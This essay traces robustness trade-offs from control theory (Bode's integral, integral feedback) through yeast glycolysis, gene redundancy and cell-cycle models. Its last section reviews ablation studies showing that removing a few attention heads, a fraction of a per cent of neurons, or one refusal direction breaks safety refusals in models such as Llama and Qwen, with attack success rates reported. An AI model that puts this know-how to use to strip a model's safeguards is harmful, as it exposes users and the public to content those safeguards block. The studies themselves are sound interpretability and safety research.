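*S* is the share of the disturbance that reaches the output. Suppose an engineer wants an output ten times the reference signal, and has a powerful but unreliable actuator with *A* = 1,000. With *C* = −0.1, *F* is −100, *S* is about 0.01 and the output is 9.9*r*. If the actuator loses half its power, the output falls only to 9.8*r*. Without feedback, an actuator with a gain of 10 would deliver 5*r* after losing half its power. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (2016) makes the same comparison for an electronic amplifier, and likens it to a gene whose output a feedback loop regulates.

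The controller has to be accurate instead. If *C* is wrong by 10 per cent, the output is wrong by 9 per cent. This is usually a good trade, because it is much easier to make a weak part precise than a powerful one.

When *F* is positive, the feedback loop amplifies disturbances. *S* is 2 at *F* = 0.5 and 10 at *F* = 0.9, and it grows without limit as *F* approaches 1. Csete and Doyle therefore measure fragility by log *S*, which is negative when feedback suppresses a disturbance and positive when feedback amplifies it.

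This calculation assumes that the system has reached a steady state, where strong negative feedback seems to have almost no drawbacks. Csete and Doyle warn that the calculation is misleading for a system that changes over time.

### Integral feedback

Their next model adds time. A prime marks a rate of change, *a* is the actuator's output and *x* is the controller's:

*a*′ = *g*(*r* + *x*)

*x*′ = −*k*₁*y* − *k*₂*x*

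*y* = *a* + *d*

The actuator now adds up its input over time, so its output keeps changing until the input is zero. A heating valve that keeps opening for as long as a room is too cold works in this way. Engineers call it integral feedback. When the system comes to rest, both rates of change are zero, so *x* = −*r* and

*y* = (*k*₂/*k*₁)*r*

Neither the disturbance nor the actuator's gain *g* appears in this result. A constant disturbance can therefore be any size, and the gain can vary enormously, without changing the output once the system has settled. Csete and Doyle mention more than 3,000 power plants that use integral feedback, and oil refineries with over 10,000 such loops. They expect integral feedback to be just as common in biology.

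The system is fragile to losing its measurement of the output. If the controller stops measuring it (*k*₁ = 0), even a constant reference signal makes the output grow without limit. This fragility is unavoidable, because a system can cancel every constant disturbance perfectly only if it contains a component whose output would keep growing without feedback. The complete loop's robustness therefore depends on a component that is extremely sensitive outside the loop.

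### Conservation of fragility

The other fragility appears while the loop is working properly. Engineers treat a changing disturbance as a sum of waves of different frequencies *ω*, and calculate *S* for each one. The result, *S*(*ω*), is the sensitivity function. For the integral loop, it follows from the three equations above that

|*S*(*ω*)|² = *ω*²(*ω*² + *k*₂²) / [(*gk*₁ − *ω*²)² + *k*₂²*ω*²]

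For a constant disturbance (*ω* = 0), *S* is zero. At very high frequencies it approaches 1, because the loop is too slow to have any effect. In between, around *ω*² = *gk*₁, the first term of the denominator is close to zero and *S* can rise above 1, because the correction comes so late that it adds to the disturbance instead of cancelling it.

Csete and Doyle plotted this loop for three gains, with *k*₁ = 0.01 and *k*₂ = 0.1. The formula gives these values:

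| Gain *g* | Settled output | Share of a slow disturbance (*ω* = 0.01) that gets through | Worst amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10*r* | 75% | 1.07 times, at *ω* = 0.05 |
| 1 | 10*r* | 10% | 1.47 times, at *ω* = 0.12 |
| 10 | 10*r* | 1% | 3.35 times, at *ω* = 0.32 |

The highest gain almost eliminates slow disturbances, but it more than triples one that repeats about every 20 time units. After a sudden shock, the output also returns to its target faster but swings back and forth on the way. The gains and losses balance exactly. For every value of *g*,

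∫₀^∞ log|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

A designer who halves disturbances over one range of frequencies must therefore accept a doubling over another range of the same width, or a smaller amplification over a wider one. Csete and Doyle call this conservation of fragility, and engineers also know it as the waterbed effect. Hendrik Bode published the theorem in 1945 in a book on feedback amplifiers. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

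The total is exactly zero only under the conditions given in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019). The loop must be stable and linear (twice the disturbance has twice the effect), and the rules governing it must not change over time. No part of it may grow exponentially when the loop is cut open. The response around the loop must also fade at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/*ω*², which means that it has at least two more poles than zeros.

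If a part is unstable by itself, growing as *e*^(*pt*), the total is π*p* instead of zero, so the loop must amplify more than it suppresses. Csete and Doyle mention in a note that the equality can become an inequality of this kind, which they consider relatively rare. But the total can also be negative. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example in which the response fades only as 1/*ω* and the total is −π/2, so the loop suppresses more than it amplifies. Csete and Doyle's statement that the result holds for arbitrary control systems is therefore too broad. The exception may matter little for physical hardware, since Stein assumes that every real loop fades faster than 1/*ω* beyond some frequency.

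Nearly all the amplification has to fit within the loop's available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which its behaviour is predictable. Stein points out that spreading it thinly over an endless range of higher frequencies would require hardware to respond precisely where no real hardware does. Balancing a stick on one hand shows the effect. A shorter stick falls faster, at a rate *p* = √(9.8/length), and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth *Ω* at 10 to 15 radians per second. Even with ideal control, the person amplifies disturbances by a factor of *e*^(π*p*/*Ω*). If *Ω* is 12.5, this factor is about 2 for a one-metre stick, 5 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres, at which point even a tiny error brings the stick down.

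Stein used the same reasoning to explain why rival teams had argued for years over the X-29, an experimental aircraft that struggled to meet military safety margins. The airframe was so unstable that the theorem left little room for any design to meet those margins. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, agrees with the general point but disputes Stein's figure for the available bandwidth. Stein had assumed that the aircraft's structural vibrations started at about 40 radians per second, but they started at about 70. So even where the theorem certainly applies, the size of the trade-off depends on details of the hardware that experts can get wrong.

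The theorem also conserves amplification, not the harm it causes, so amplifying a frequency at which no disturbance ever occurs does no harm. Csete and Doyle conclude that good design puts the amplification where it is tolerable and uncertainty is small, as the planner of a HOT forest puts large patches where sparks are rare. This can make a system far safer in practice, as long as the disturbances stay at the frequencies it suppresses.

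### Why yeast metabolism oscillates

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, give the fullest biological case. Glycolysis is the pathway by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of their activity. In yeast, the concentrations of the chemicals involved sometimes rise and fall rhythmically. Researchers had studied these oscillations since the 1960s without establishing what purpose, if any, they served.

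Glycolysis uses two molecules of ATP in its early steps and produces four later, so a shortage of ATP can slow the process that would relieve it. Chandra and colleagues reduced this to a model with two quantities, ATP and a pool of intermediate chemicals. In the model, ATP inhibits the enzyme that controls the early steps, with strength *h*. This inhibition is the main feedback, and it weakens when ATP runs low, which speeds up the pathway.

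With their standard values for glycolysis, a small rise in the cell's demand for ATP lowers the ATP level by 1/(*h* − 1) times as much, in percentage terms. Stronger feedback therefore keeps ATP steadier. But the model is stable only if

0 < *h* − 1 < *k* + 2*j*

where *k* is the rate of the later reactions and *j* is the strength of a second feedback, from ATP to a later enzyme. Take *k* = 3 and *j* = 0. If demand rises by 10 per cent, ATP settles 10 per cent lower at *h* = 2 and 5 per cent lower at *h* = 3. At *h* = 4 the drop would be only 3.3 per cent, but this is the edge of stability, and the ATP level starts to oscillate and never settles. A cell could avoid this by making more of the later enzymes, which raises *k*, or by adding the second feedback, which requires a more complex enzyme. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations have no direct purpose. They are a side effect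 of keeping ATP steady with limited resources.

That limit belongs to one simple model with constant feedback strength. Chandra and colleagues then used control theory to derive limits for any linear feedback on the first enzyme, however complex. Their version of Bode's theorem is stricter than the original because the pathway consumes its own product. Frequencies well above *k* count for little in the balance, so the cell can't push the amplification up to high frequencies and must accept it within a narrower range. They also prove that the worst amplification is at least

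(*k* + *p*)/(*k* − *p*)

where *p* is the rate at which the pathway would run away without the main feedback. In their model this comes to 2.4 for *k* = 1 and 1.5 for *k* = 3, and adding the second feedback with *j* = 1 lowers the latter figure to 1.4. More enzyme and more complex regulation buy real robustness, but neither brings the minimum down to 1.

The experimental support is suggestive but thinner, as the experiments fit the trade-off but did not measure it. Chandra and colleagues tried to create the worst conditions in living yeast by growing it on ethanol, starving it briefly and then switching it to glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling, as the theory predicts, while cells grown on glucose did not. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition they tried. They wrote that sustained oscillations in yeast were known only from cell extracts and dense suspensions,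 but *Emergence of collective oscillations in adaptive cells* (2019) cites many studies in which individual cells went on oscillating at their own frequencies. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has little quantitative predictive power, and that *k* and *p* rest on assumptions about the enzymes.

### How far the result reaches in biology

Csete and Doyle write that such trade-offs "presumably" dominate and constrain evolution. The proof applies to any feedback loop that meets its conditions, biological or not. It doesn't establish how many biological networks meet those conditions, or how much the resulting amplification has mattered for survival.

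Other models show a similar pattern. *Cell lineage branching as a strategy for proliferative control* (2015) finds that stronger feedback on how often dividing cells renew themselves improves control of slow disturbances but worsens control of fast ones. *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed* (2026) derives a different limit, under which feedback can't reduce a network's internal noise indefinitely without making its response weaker or slower.

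Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) challenge the word "presumably" most directly, in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*. They consider it mostly unknown whether feedback in organisms brings trade-offs like those in engineering. They modelled five small gene circuits and asked whether a single design could simultaneously minimise the effects of changes in two biochemical parameters. In two circuits, reducing one effect increased the other, although some background gene activity reduced or removed this conflict. The other three circuits had no such conflict.

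This doesn't contradict Bode's theorem, because Tran and colleagues studied steady states and small changes to a circuit's parts, not disturbances at different frequencies. A circuit without a trade-off also isn't necessarily robust. One of the three circuits without a trade-off was a gene that activates itself, and even its best design passes on every change in feedback strength without reducing it. Still, their results count against any general rule that greater robustness in one respect must reduce robustness in another.

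Organisms can also reduce these limits. Bode's theorem applies to a loop that reacts to what has already happened, but Chandra and colleagues note that sight, hearing and daily rhythms give an organism advance information about disturbances, which can make the trade-off much less severe. In *Internal Feedback in Biological Control*, Sarma, Li and colleagues (2021) describe severe trade-offs between speed and accuracy in biological hardware, but suggest, based on simplified models, that diversity among the components can lessen them.

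### The omission of redundancy

Csete and Doyle leave redundancy out of their discussion. They explain in a note that it is critical for robustness to component failure, but is already widely appreciated and adds only modest complexity.

That omission limits what a developer who spreads refusal over many attention heads can learn from their review. If the aim is for refusal to survive the loss of a few heads, the developer needs robustness to component failure, which Csete and Doyle set aside. Neither the stripped-down 777 nor Bode's theorem shows that this kind of protection must create an equal fragility elsewhere. The theorem concerns disturbances acting on a feedback loop, and spare parts can work in parallel without a feedback loop.

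The omission also affects their evidence from *E. coli*. Biologists identified its essential genes by disabling one gene at a time, so a gene with a working substitute would look inessential even if losing both would kill the cell. Some of the other 3,700 genes may therefore be backups for one another, and this method cannot distinguish them from genes that matter only outside the laboratory.

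## What does it cost a living network to spread a function over many parts?

Bode's theorem, which Csete and Doyle applied to biology, concerns feedback loops. It doesn't cover a cell that survives the loss of a gene because something else does the gene's work. The work may be done by a spare copy (redundancy) or by a set of parts with different jobs (distributed robustness). In a third case, degeneracy, unlike parts have partly overlapping jobs and can replace one another in some conditions but not in others. The boundaries between these categories are loose, because degeneracy often makes distributed robustness possible, but their costs differ.

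### Spare copies

Mice have two genes for cyclin E, a protein that helps a cell begin copying its DNA. Mice missing only one of these genes had no obvious abnormalities, while mice missing both died in the womb, according to knockout experiments cited in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms Are Molecular* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008).

If damage disables each copy independently with probability *q*, it disables all *n* copies with probability *q*^*n*. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* checked this in cells carrying one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Heavy mutation stopped 73.7 per cent of the single-copy variants from glowing. Squaring that figure predicts 54 per cent for two copies, but the experiment measured 59 per cent. If the gap is more than measurement error, the two copies failed together slightly more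 often than independent copies would. A second copy reduces the risk by a much larger factor when failures are rare, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand at *q* = 0.01.

Spare copies take material to build, and they tend not to last. While one copy works, a mutation in the other does no harm, so natural selection doesn't remove it. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* describes a theory in which a duplicated pair is fully redundant only briefly, and most duplicates then disappear. The survivors usually take on different jobs. The "hares" in Zhou and colleagues' simulated forests lost unused firebreaks in a similar way. But redundancy between genes may last longer than the theory predicts. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, found high levels of redundancy even among very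 old duplicates.

### Brakes at different steps

The vulva, the egg-laying organ of the worm *C. elegans*, is a well-studied case of distributed robustness. Six cells in a row can build it, and normally three do so in response to a signal from a neighbouring cell. Several proteins weaken this signal. SLI-1 promotes the breakdown of the receptor that picks it up, and GAP-1 inhibits a protein that relays it inside the cell. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, report that worms lacking only one of these two proteins develop the normal pattern, but in worms lacking both, too many cells help build the organ. The two proteins are not copies of each other.

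Their explanation is that exactly three cells respond over a wide range of signal strengths. Losing one brake strengthens the signal but keeps it within that range, while losing both pushes it outside. So losing one brake has an effect, but it can't be seen in the finished organ.

Mutations that use up part of the margin can accumulate because they do no visible harm. When stress pushes the system past its limit, their effects can appear together, and Félix and Wagner expect the vast majority to be harmful in the new conditions. The margin also needs natural selection to maintain it. Normally at most about one worm in a thousand has an error in the pattern, but errors became more common in most of the laboratory lines that had accumulated mutations over 400 generations with natural selection largely disabled.

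Redundancy can also hide damage. In the simulations in *A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity*, extra copies made networks more robust, but at high levels of redundancy, mutations did more harm in combination than their separate effects would predict. Up to about 50 per cent redundancy, this compounding was weak compared with the gain in robustness. A heavily protected network may therefore fail with little warning.

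### Parts that can change jobs

In *Degeneracy*, a self-described opinion paper, Whitacre (2010) argues that components whose functions partly overlap are a fundamental source of robustness in biology. One of its examples is the breakdown of glucose, which can follow either glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Each can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell's chemistry differ. Another is a family of yeast proteins called adhesins, which usually have separate roles during development but can perform each other's functions if the cell changes how much of each it makes.

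Overlap can also let a surplus in one job cover a shortage in another, even when no protein can do both. Suppose some proteins can do job 1 or job 2, and others can do job 2 or job 3. If job 3 has too few proteins and job 1 has too many, a protein of the first type can move from job 1 to job 2, which frees one of the second type to move from job 2 to job 3. Spare proteins that could only do job 1 would not relieve the shortage.

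Whitacre reports simulations comparing systems of identical proteins with systems of proteins whose functions partly overlapped, with the total number of protein functions held constant. The overlapping systems were exceptionally robust and could also evolve many more new traits. *Networked buffering* traced the advantage in robustness to the chains of reassignment. When a protein could be reassigned only if its own functions directly matched the lost ones, the overlapping systems were no more robust than the systems of identical proteins.

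In these simulations, spreading functions increased robustness without using more protein functions. But the simulations are abstract, and a real cell would need a way to move proteins to the right job, which could fail. Whitacre accepts that new components can bring new vulnerabilities. Selection can still favour a new component if the conditions it protects against are more frequent and damaging than those it makes worse. This is close to highly optimised tolerance (HOT), except that the new fragility may be much smaller than the old one.

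### How much do genomes rely on copies?

In 2005 Andreas Wagner compared redundancy with distributed robustness as explanations for why organisms survive so many mutations. He concluded from large gene-deletion studies and from how duplicated genes diverge that distributed robustness was at least as important as redundancy.

Duplicate genes can't fully explain why worms tolerate the silencing of individual genes. Conant and Wagner's *Duplicate genes and robustness to transient gene knockouts in Caenorhabditis elegans* uses results from an experiment that temporarily silenced more than 13,000 genes. Silencing had no detectable effect for 96 per cent of genes with a duplicate and 88.7 per cent of genes without one. A duplicate therefore cut the chance of a visible effect from about 11 per cent to 4, but most genes without a duplicate also seemed dispensable.

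According to *Power provides protection*, about a fifth of yeast genes are essential for growth, and another two fifths can be deleted one at a time with no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions. *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (2003) estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of these silent deletions. Distributed robustness need not explain all of the remainder, which is up to three quarters, because some of those genes may matter only outside the laboratory, as with *E. coli*. Switching off a language model's attention heads one at a time gives similarly ambiguous results, since a head that seems useless may have a backup.

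*Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that other researchers have challenged the claim that distributed robustness matters more than redundancy. Exactly how much distributed robustness contributes remains uncertain, but the wiring it needs is common. Wagner and Wright (2007), in *Alternative routes and mutational robustness in complex regulatory networks*, examined two large gene-regulation networks and 15 signalling networks and found that several routes usually connect a regulator to its target.

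### A test of HOT on the cell cycle

Cell division is a good place to look for the fragility that HOT predicts, because cells have evolved many controls over it, yet it still fails in cancer. Nayak and colleagues used three published models of these controls, one each for the checkpoint before a cell copies its DNA (G1/S), the checkpoint before it divides (G2/M), and the whole cycle. These had 44, 40 and 74 parameters respectively, such as the rate at which a cell makes or destroys a protein.

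Many of these values are uncertain, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation with many random inputs. They made up to 500 versions of each model, randomly changing every parameter by up to a factor of ten. In each version they calculated how strongly a small change in each parameter altered the amounts of all the proteins over time. They averaged the results, ranked the parameters and counted how many of the highest-ranked ones accounted for 95 per cent of the total sensitivity.

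| Model | Parameters behind 95% of the sensitivity | Among the most fragile steps |
|---|---|---|
| G1/S checkpoint | 29 of 44 | switching the enzyme CDC25 off; making cyclin E |
| G2/M checkpoint | 13 of 40 | activation by CDC25 of the protein complex that starts division |
| Whole cycle | 57 of 74 | the efficiency of protein production |

The rankings barely changed with the numerical method, and they held up whether the researchers varied the G1/S parameters by 50 per cent or by a factor of a hundred. This suggests that the network's wiring matters more than the exact rates.

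Nayak and colleagues then compared the fragile steps with cancer research. Flavopiridol, which blocks several of the enzymes that drive the cell cycle, was in 52 active early-stage trials, alone or with other drugs. A more selective drug against the cyclin E complex had reached a first clinical trial, and CDC25 inhibitors had slowed tumour growth in the laboratory. Nayak and colleagues concluded that the cell cycle's controls are HOT networks.

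This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Drug developers choose targets that biologists already consider important to cell division, and biologists build models around the same proteins, so some agreement was likely anyway. The fact that a drug is in a trial also doesn't show that it works. The paper doesn't count how many trials targeted steps that were robust in the models, and it calls its comparison "anecdotal".

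The sensitivity figures are also weak evidence for HOT. If every parameter mattered equally, 95 per cent of them would account for 95 per cent of the sensitivity. Only the G2/M model, at 32 per cent, is strikingly uneven. Any network will have some steps more sensitive than others, whether or not evolution has optimised it. To test HOT, the researchers would have needed to separate the disturbances cells evolved to withstand from unfamiliar ones, or to compare the real wiring with a less optimised version.

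Modellers also can't detect protection that they left out of a model. In the G1/S model, cyclin E is a single protein and its production is highly fragile, yet mice can do without either of their two cyclin E genes. Mice without CDK2, the enzyme that cyclin E activates, are born healthy. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge these results and suggest that redundant proteins or subsystems may compensate. They also describe their models as coarse and structurally incomplete.

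### Is robustness conserved?

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist, has tried to state the trade-off as a general law. *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks* sets out Kitano's measure of a system's robustness *R* for a particular function:

*R* = ∫ *ψ*(*p*) *D*(*p*) d*p*

Here *ψ*(*p*) is the probability of perturbation *p*, and *D*(*p*) is how much of the function survives it. *D* is 1 if the perturbation does no harm and 0 if the function fails. The integral covers every perturbation under consideration.

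Kitano's conjecture, modelled on Bode's theorem, concerns a system tuned in two ways for different perturbations. If all perturbations count equally, the two versions should have the same total robustness:

∫ [*D*₁(*p*) − *D*₂(*p*)] d*p* = 0

This equation defines conservation but doesn't prove that it holds. Bode derived the balance from the behaviour of feedback loops, but the definition of *R* doesn't require gains to equal losses. The earlier two-region HOT example is a counterexample. Let *D* be the share left after a strike on either region. With three units of protection in one region and one in the other, *D* is 0.67 and 0 respectively, so *R* is 0.33 when strikes are equally likely. With the same four units split evenly, *D* is 0.5 in both regions, so the total, *R*, rises to 0.5.

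Kitano (2010) later narrowed the claim in *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, arguing that the trade-off may hold only when a system is sufficiently optimised, and that robustness need not be conserved while the design can still be improved. This is more plausible, because a change to a design with slack can improve several things at once. Once a design is as good as its resources allow, improving it in one respect must make something else worse, though not necessarily by the same amount. It is hard to show how close a real cell is to that limit.

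Robustness can also have drawbacks other than fragility. Kitano's earlier review, *Biological robustness* (2004), includes performance and resource demands among the trade-offs. A cell with a spare gene may use more material and grow slightly more slowly without gaining a new weakness of comparable size.

### When one protection brings another

Robustness to one disturbance can also increase robustness to another if both act on the cell in the same way. In Félix and Wagner's example, an environmental change that makes a protein break down faster may have much the same effect as a mutation that makes the cell produce less of it, so a cell that tolerates one is likely to tolerate the other.

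Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, tested for a trade-off between robustness to environmental change and robustness to mutation in 4,656 strains of yeast, each missing one gene. For each strain, Lehner counted the environments in which it grew poorly and the additional mutations that killed or weakened it. Strains that coped badly with one kind of disturbance tended to cope badly with the other, the opposite of what a simple trade-off would predict. The rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That looks modest, but two laboratories' measures of environmental robustness agreed with each other no better. Strains fragile in these ways also tended to vary more from cell to cell in a constant environment, although this link was weaker.

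This is the best evidence here against a universal trade-off, because it comes from living cells and covers nearly all the genes that yeast can survive without. But it can't rule out a disadvantage in some untested condition. Deleting a gene also measures only what the cell loses without it, so these experiments can't show what the cell gave up to evolve the gene.

Using the same parts for several jobs might create a different conflict, in which protecting one job leaves another vulnerable. Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Multifunctionality and Robustness Trade-Offs in Model Genetic Circuits*, looked for this conflict in simulated circuits of genes that switch one another on or off. A circuit performed a function if, starting from one specified pattern of gene activity, it settled into another specified pattern. They measured robustness as the share of single wiring changes that left the function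 intact.

The robustness of one function was either uncorrelated or weakly positively correlated with that of the other, so making one more robust did not generally make the other less so. However, requiring a second function made suitable circuits much rarer. Of about 86 trillion possible circuits with six genes, roughly 59 billion could perform a given function, but only about 20 million could perform two. In a sample of 12-gene circuits with two functions, a typical circuit kept any one function after half of all single changes, but kept both after only a quarter. Martin and Wagner found that evolution could still reach highly robust circuits in small steps, provided that enough alternative designs could perform both functions.

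### What determines the cost

These results suggest that a trade-off is most likely when protection is scarce and the disturbances require different defences. *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, an essay on plant biology, goes further, treating high robustness as incompatible with high efficiency. Spare copies fit that view because the cell has to build parts it may never need, but the overlapping proteins in Whitacre's simulations fit it less well, since they gained robustness from a better arrangement of the same functions.

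A function spread over many parts can still depend on one shared resource. *Power provides protection* links yeast's capacity to generate energy with its robustness to mutation. If many compensating processes need energy at once, a shortage could weaken them all, even if they do different jobs. Counting the processes would not reveal this risk of common-cause failure.

The same weakness can come from how a network's parts are connected. Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, identified more than 300 gene products that protect yeast against environmental variation and found them highly connected to other genes and proteins. Lehner's correlation partly reflects such hubs. A gene that protects against many disturbances is efficient, but losing it exposes the cell to all of them.

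*Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* (Ghosh Roy, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a related pattern in six species, from bacteria to humans. Signals enter a core of regulators that can all influence one another, directly or indirectly, and then fan out to thousands of other genes. The core contains 54 of the 220 regulators in the *E. coli* network and 1,187 of the 1,456 in the human one. The many routes through the core can compensate for the loss of a few regulators, but a large enough disturbance to it can disrupt everything downstream. Ghosh Roy and colleagues infer these effects from the network's shape and earlier research, so how large a disturbance each species could withstand is unknown.

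## How concentrated is refusal inside present language models?

Ghosh Roy and colleagues could only infer how much damage a cell's regulators would withstand, whereas researchers can measure a language model's tolerance for damage more directly through ablation. Their results suggest that refusal in most models tested depends on a small share of the network, but the researchers disagree about where that share is.

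### A few heads out of a thousand

For each of 50 harmful requests, Huang and colleagues ranked attention heads by how strongly each one wrote along the refusal direction at the last token. They then switched off the top-ranked heads and had another model judge the answer. In all four models tested, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, switching off a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. Llama-3, for example, wrote a fluent harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off. Certain heads near the middle of Llama-2 ranked in the top 50 for every request.

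The number of heads needed is approximate. The score ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so a head that reduces refusal can also rank highly. In Qwen, the share of answers in which the model said it did not understand the request rose from zero with 50 heads ablated to 46 per cent with 200. These answers were harmless, but Huang and colleagues attributed them to confusion rather than a recovery of refusal.

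Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found even stronger concentration in an earlier study, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They ablated each of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads in turn, and most ablations made almost no difference. But in a plain question-and-answer format, ablating the most important head for each request raised the attack success rate from 4 to 64 per cent. With the model's official chat format and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the rate rose from zero to just over 30 per cent, which is about half the increase but still a large effect for one head.

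The effect also depended on how Zhou and colleagues ablated a head. One method made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it could no longer pick out the important ones. The other shrank the head's output almost to nothing. When they chose up to five heads for a whole set of requests, the first method raised the attack success rate by over 60 points on average, while the second raised it by two points at most. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads hardly overlapped. A head with uniform attention still writes to the residual stream, and later layers may process its output as usual, which could explain why the first method weakens refusal more.

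### Different measures, different maps

Huang and colleagues found that the important heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas they say Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers. The difference is probably smaller than this summary suggests. Zhou and colleagues' most important head in Llama-2 is in one of the first few layers, but when *ASGuard* (2025) repeated their method, the important heads were scattered across early and late layers.

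A third measure locates refusal differently. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, ranked heads by how much they attend to the system prompt while the model generates its answer.

| Study | What gives a head a high rank | Where the top heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Its output has a large component along the refusal direction | Mostly middle and upper layers |
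| Zhou and colleagues | Ablating it greatly changes the model's final activations on harmful requests | The top head of Llama-2 is in an early layer |
| Srivastava and Panda | It pays a lot of attention to the system prompt | In Llama-3, nine of the top 20 are in the first layer |

The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues studied both Llama-2 and Llama-3. The measures also detect different things. An early head might detect the words that make a request harmful and pass this information on without writing along the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues' score would miss such a head, but Zhou and colleagues' would probably catch it, because breaking an early head can alter everything that later layers compute. The maps could therefore describe different stages of the same process. To confirm this, researchers would need to trace the signal from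 the early heads to the later ones.

### Neurons and layers

Refusal looks at least as concentrated in neurons. *Tripwire* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which removing fewer than 0.6 per cent of the neurons in a layer broke a model's safety training.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared heads and neurons within one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave every part an on-off switch and used training to find a small set whose removal would end refusal. This can reveal combinations that ranking parts one at a time would miss.

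| Parts removed | Attack success rate | Fall in general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | – |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 10.4 points |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 5.5 points |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 5.5 points |

Removing a far smaller share of neurons damaged refusal more than removing attention heads did, and damaged general knowledge less. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate neurons from heads, because Yu and colleagues also count single units inside the attention stage as neurons, so their search could pick out parts of heads. A head contains many such units, and removing a whole head may destroy abilities unrelated to refusal.

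A very small set of neurons can strongly affect how a model refuses without determining whether it refuses. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 neurons out of 350,208 in Qwen3-4B that seemed to control refusal. Ablating them changed the form of the response to 80 per cent of 520 harmful requests, yet the model almost never complied. The neurons controlled which stock refusal the model used. A test that checked only for the usual wording might have counted many of these answers as failures to refuse.

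Zhou and colleagues compared ablating three attention heads in Llama-2 with an earlier method that pruned selected layers, which are a coarser unit. Pruning layers changed about 3 per cent of the model's parameters and reached an attack success rate of 58 per cent, whereas ablating the three heads changed 0.018 per cent and reached 72 per cent.

Comparing layers gives more information about the order of the steps in refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that, in a 16-layer model, removing the refusal direction had the most effect when the direction came from layers 7 to 10. The 50 neurons that controlled wording in Qwen3-4B were all in the last fifth of the network. These results are consistent with a rough sequence in which early layers detect harmful content, middle layers determine whether the model refuses and late layers set the wording, although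 the evidence for each stage comes from a different model.

### Several directions, little backup

In 2024, experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggested that a single direction controlled refusal in each model. Later studies have found more such directions. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, where any direction in a cone could control refusal.

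In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of eleven sets of requests. The requests in some sets were harmful, while those in others were too vague to answer or asked for something the model couldn't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the eleven had almost the same effect, increasing refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

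Removing the direction for harmful requests, by contrast, caused refusals on safety grounds to collapse, but the models still turned down roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. So these models have more than one mechanism for refusing, but the mechanisms that remained did not compensate for the loss of safety refusals.

In four models, Coalson and Hong removed only the direction given by the usual subtraction, and the attack success rate rose sharply. They conclude that whatever redundancy exists among the other directions is "not functional". They also found that six types of jailbreak all weakened activation along this direction, by up to 83 per cent, so attackers who can change only the text may be exploiting the models' dependence on it.

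Several directions can each cause refusal even when none can make up for the loss of another. Suppose a model refuses whenever its signals along two directions add up to more than 1. If a harmful request produces signals of 0.7 and 0.6, the model refuses, but it would comply if it lost either signal. If the request produces signals of 1.2 and 1.1, either is enough by itself. Adding a strong signal along one direction triggers refusal in both cases, so researchers have to remove a signal to find out whether the other is enough.

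### Why training may concentrate refusal

Refusals in training data tend to start the same way, often with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Labunets argues that this repetition helps concentrate refusal in a few directions.

The argument starts with how training adjusts a model to produce the first token of a refusal. Let *w*(*r*) be the vector that the model's output stage associates with that token, *p* the model's predicted probabilities for all tokens, and *W* the matrix of all their vectors. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the final activation is

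*g* = *Wp* − *w*(*r*)

Training moves the activation opposite to *g*, and so towards *w*(*r*). Examples all push towards the same vector if every refusal starts with the same token, but in different directions if the openings vary.

Labunets measures this spread by stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a set of vectors. It is 1 if they all lie along one line. For the opening tokens alone, it has a simple formula:

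stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common opening)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80 per cent of refusals start with the same token, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four opening tokens. An equal split among opening tokens doesn't guarantee an equal spread inside the model, because the prediction term *Wp* and the earlier layers can both change the spread.

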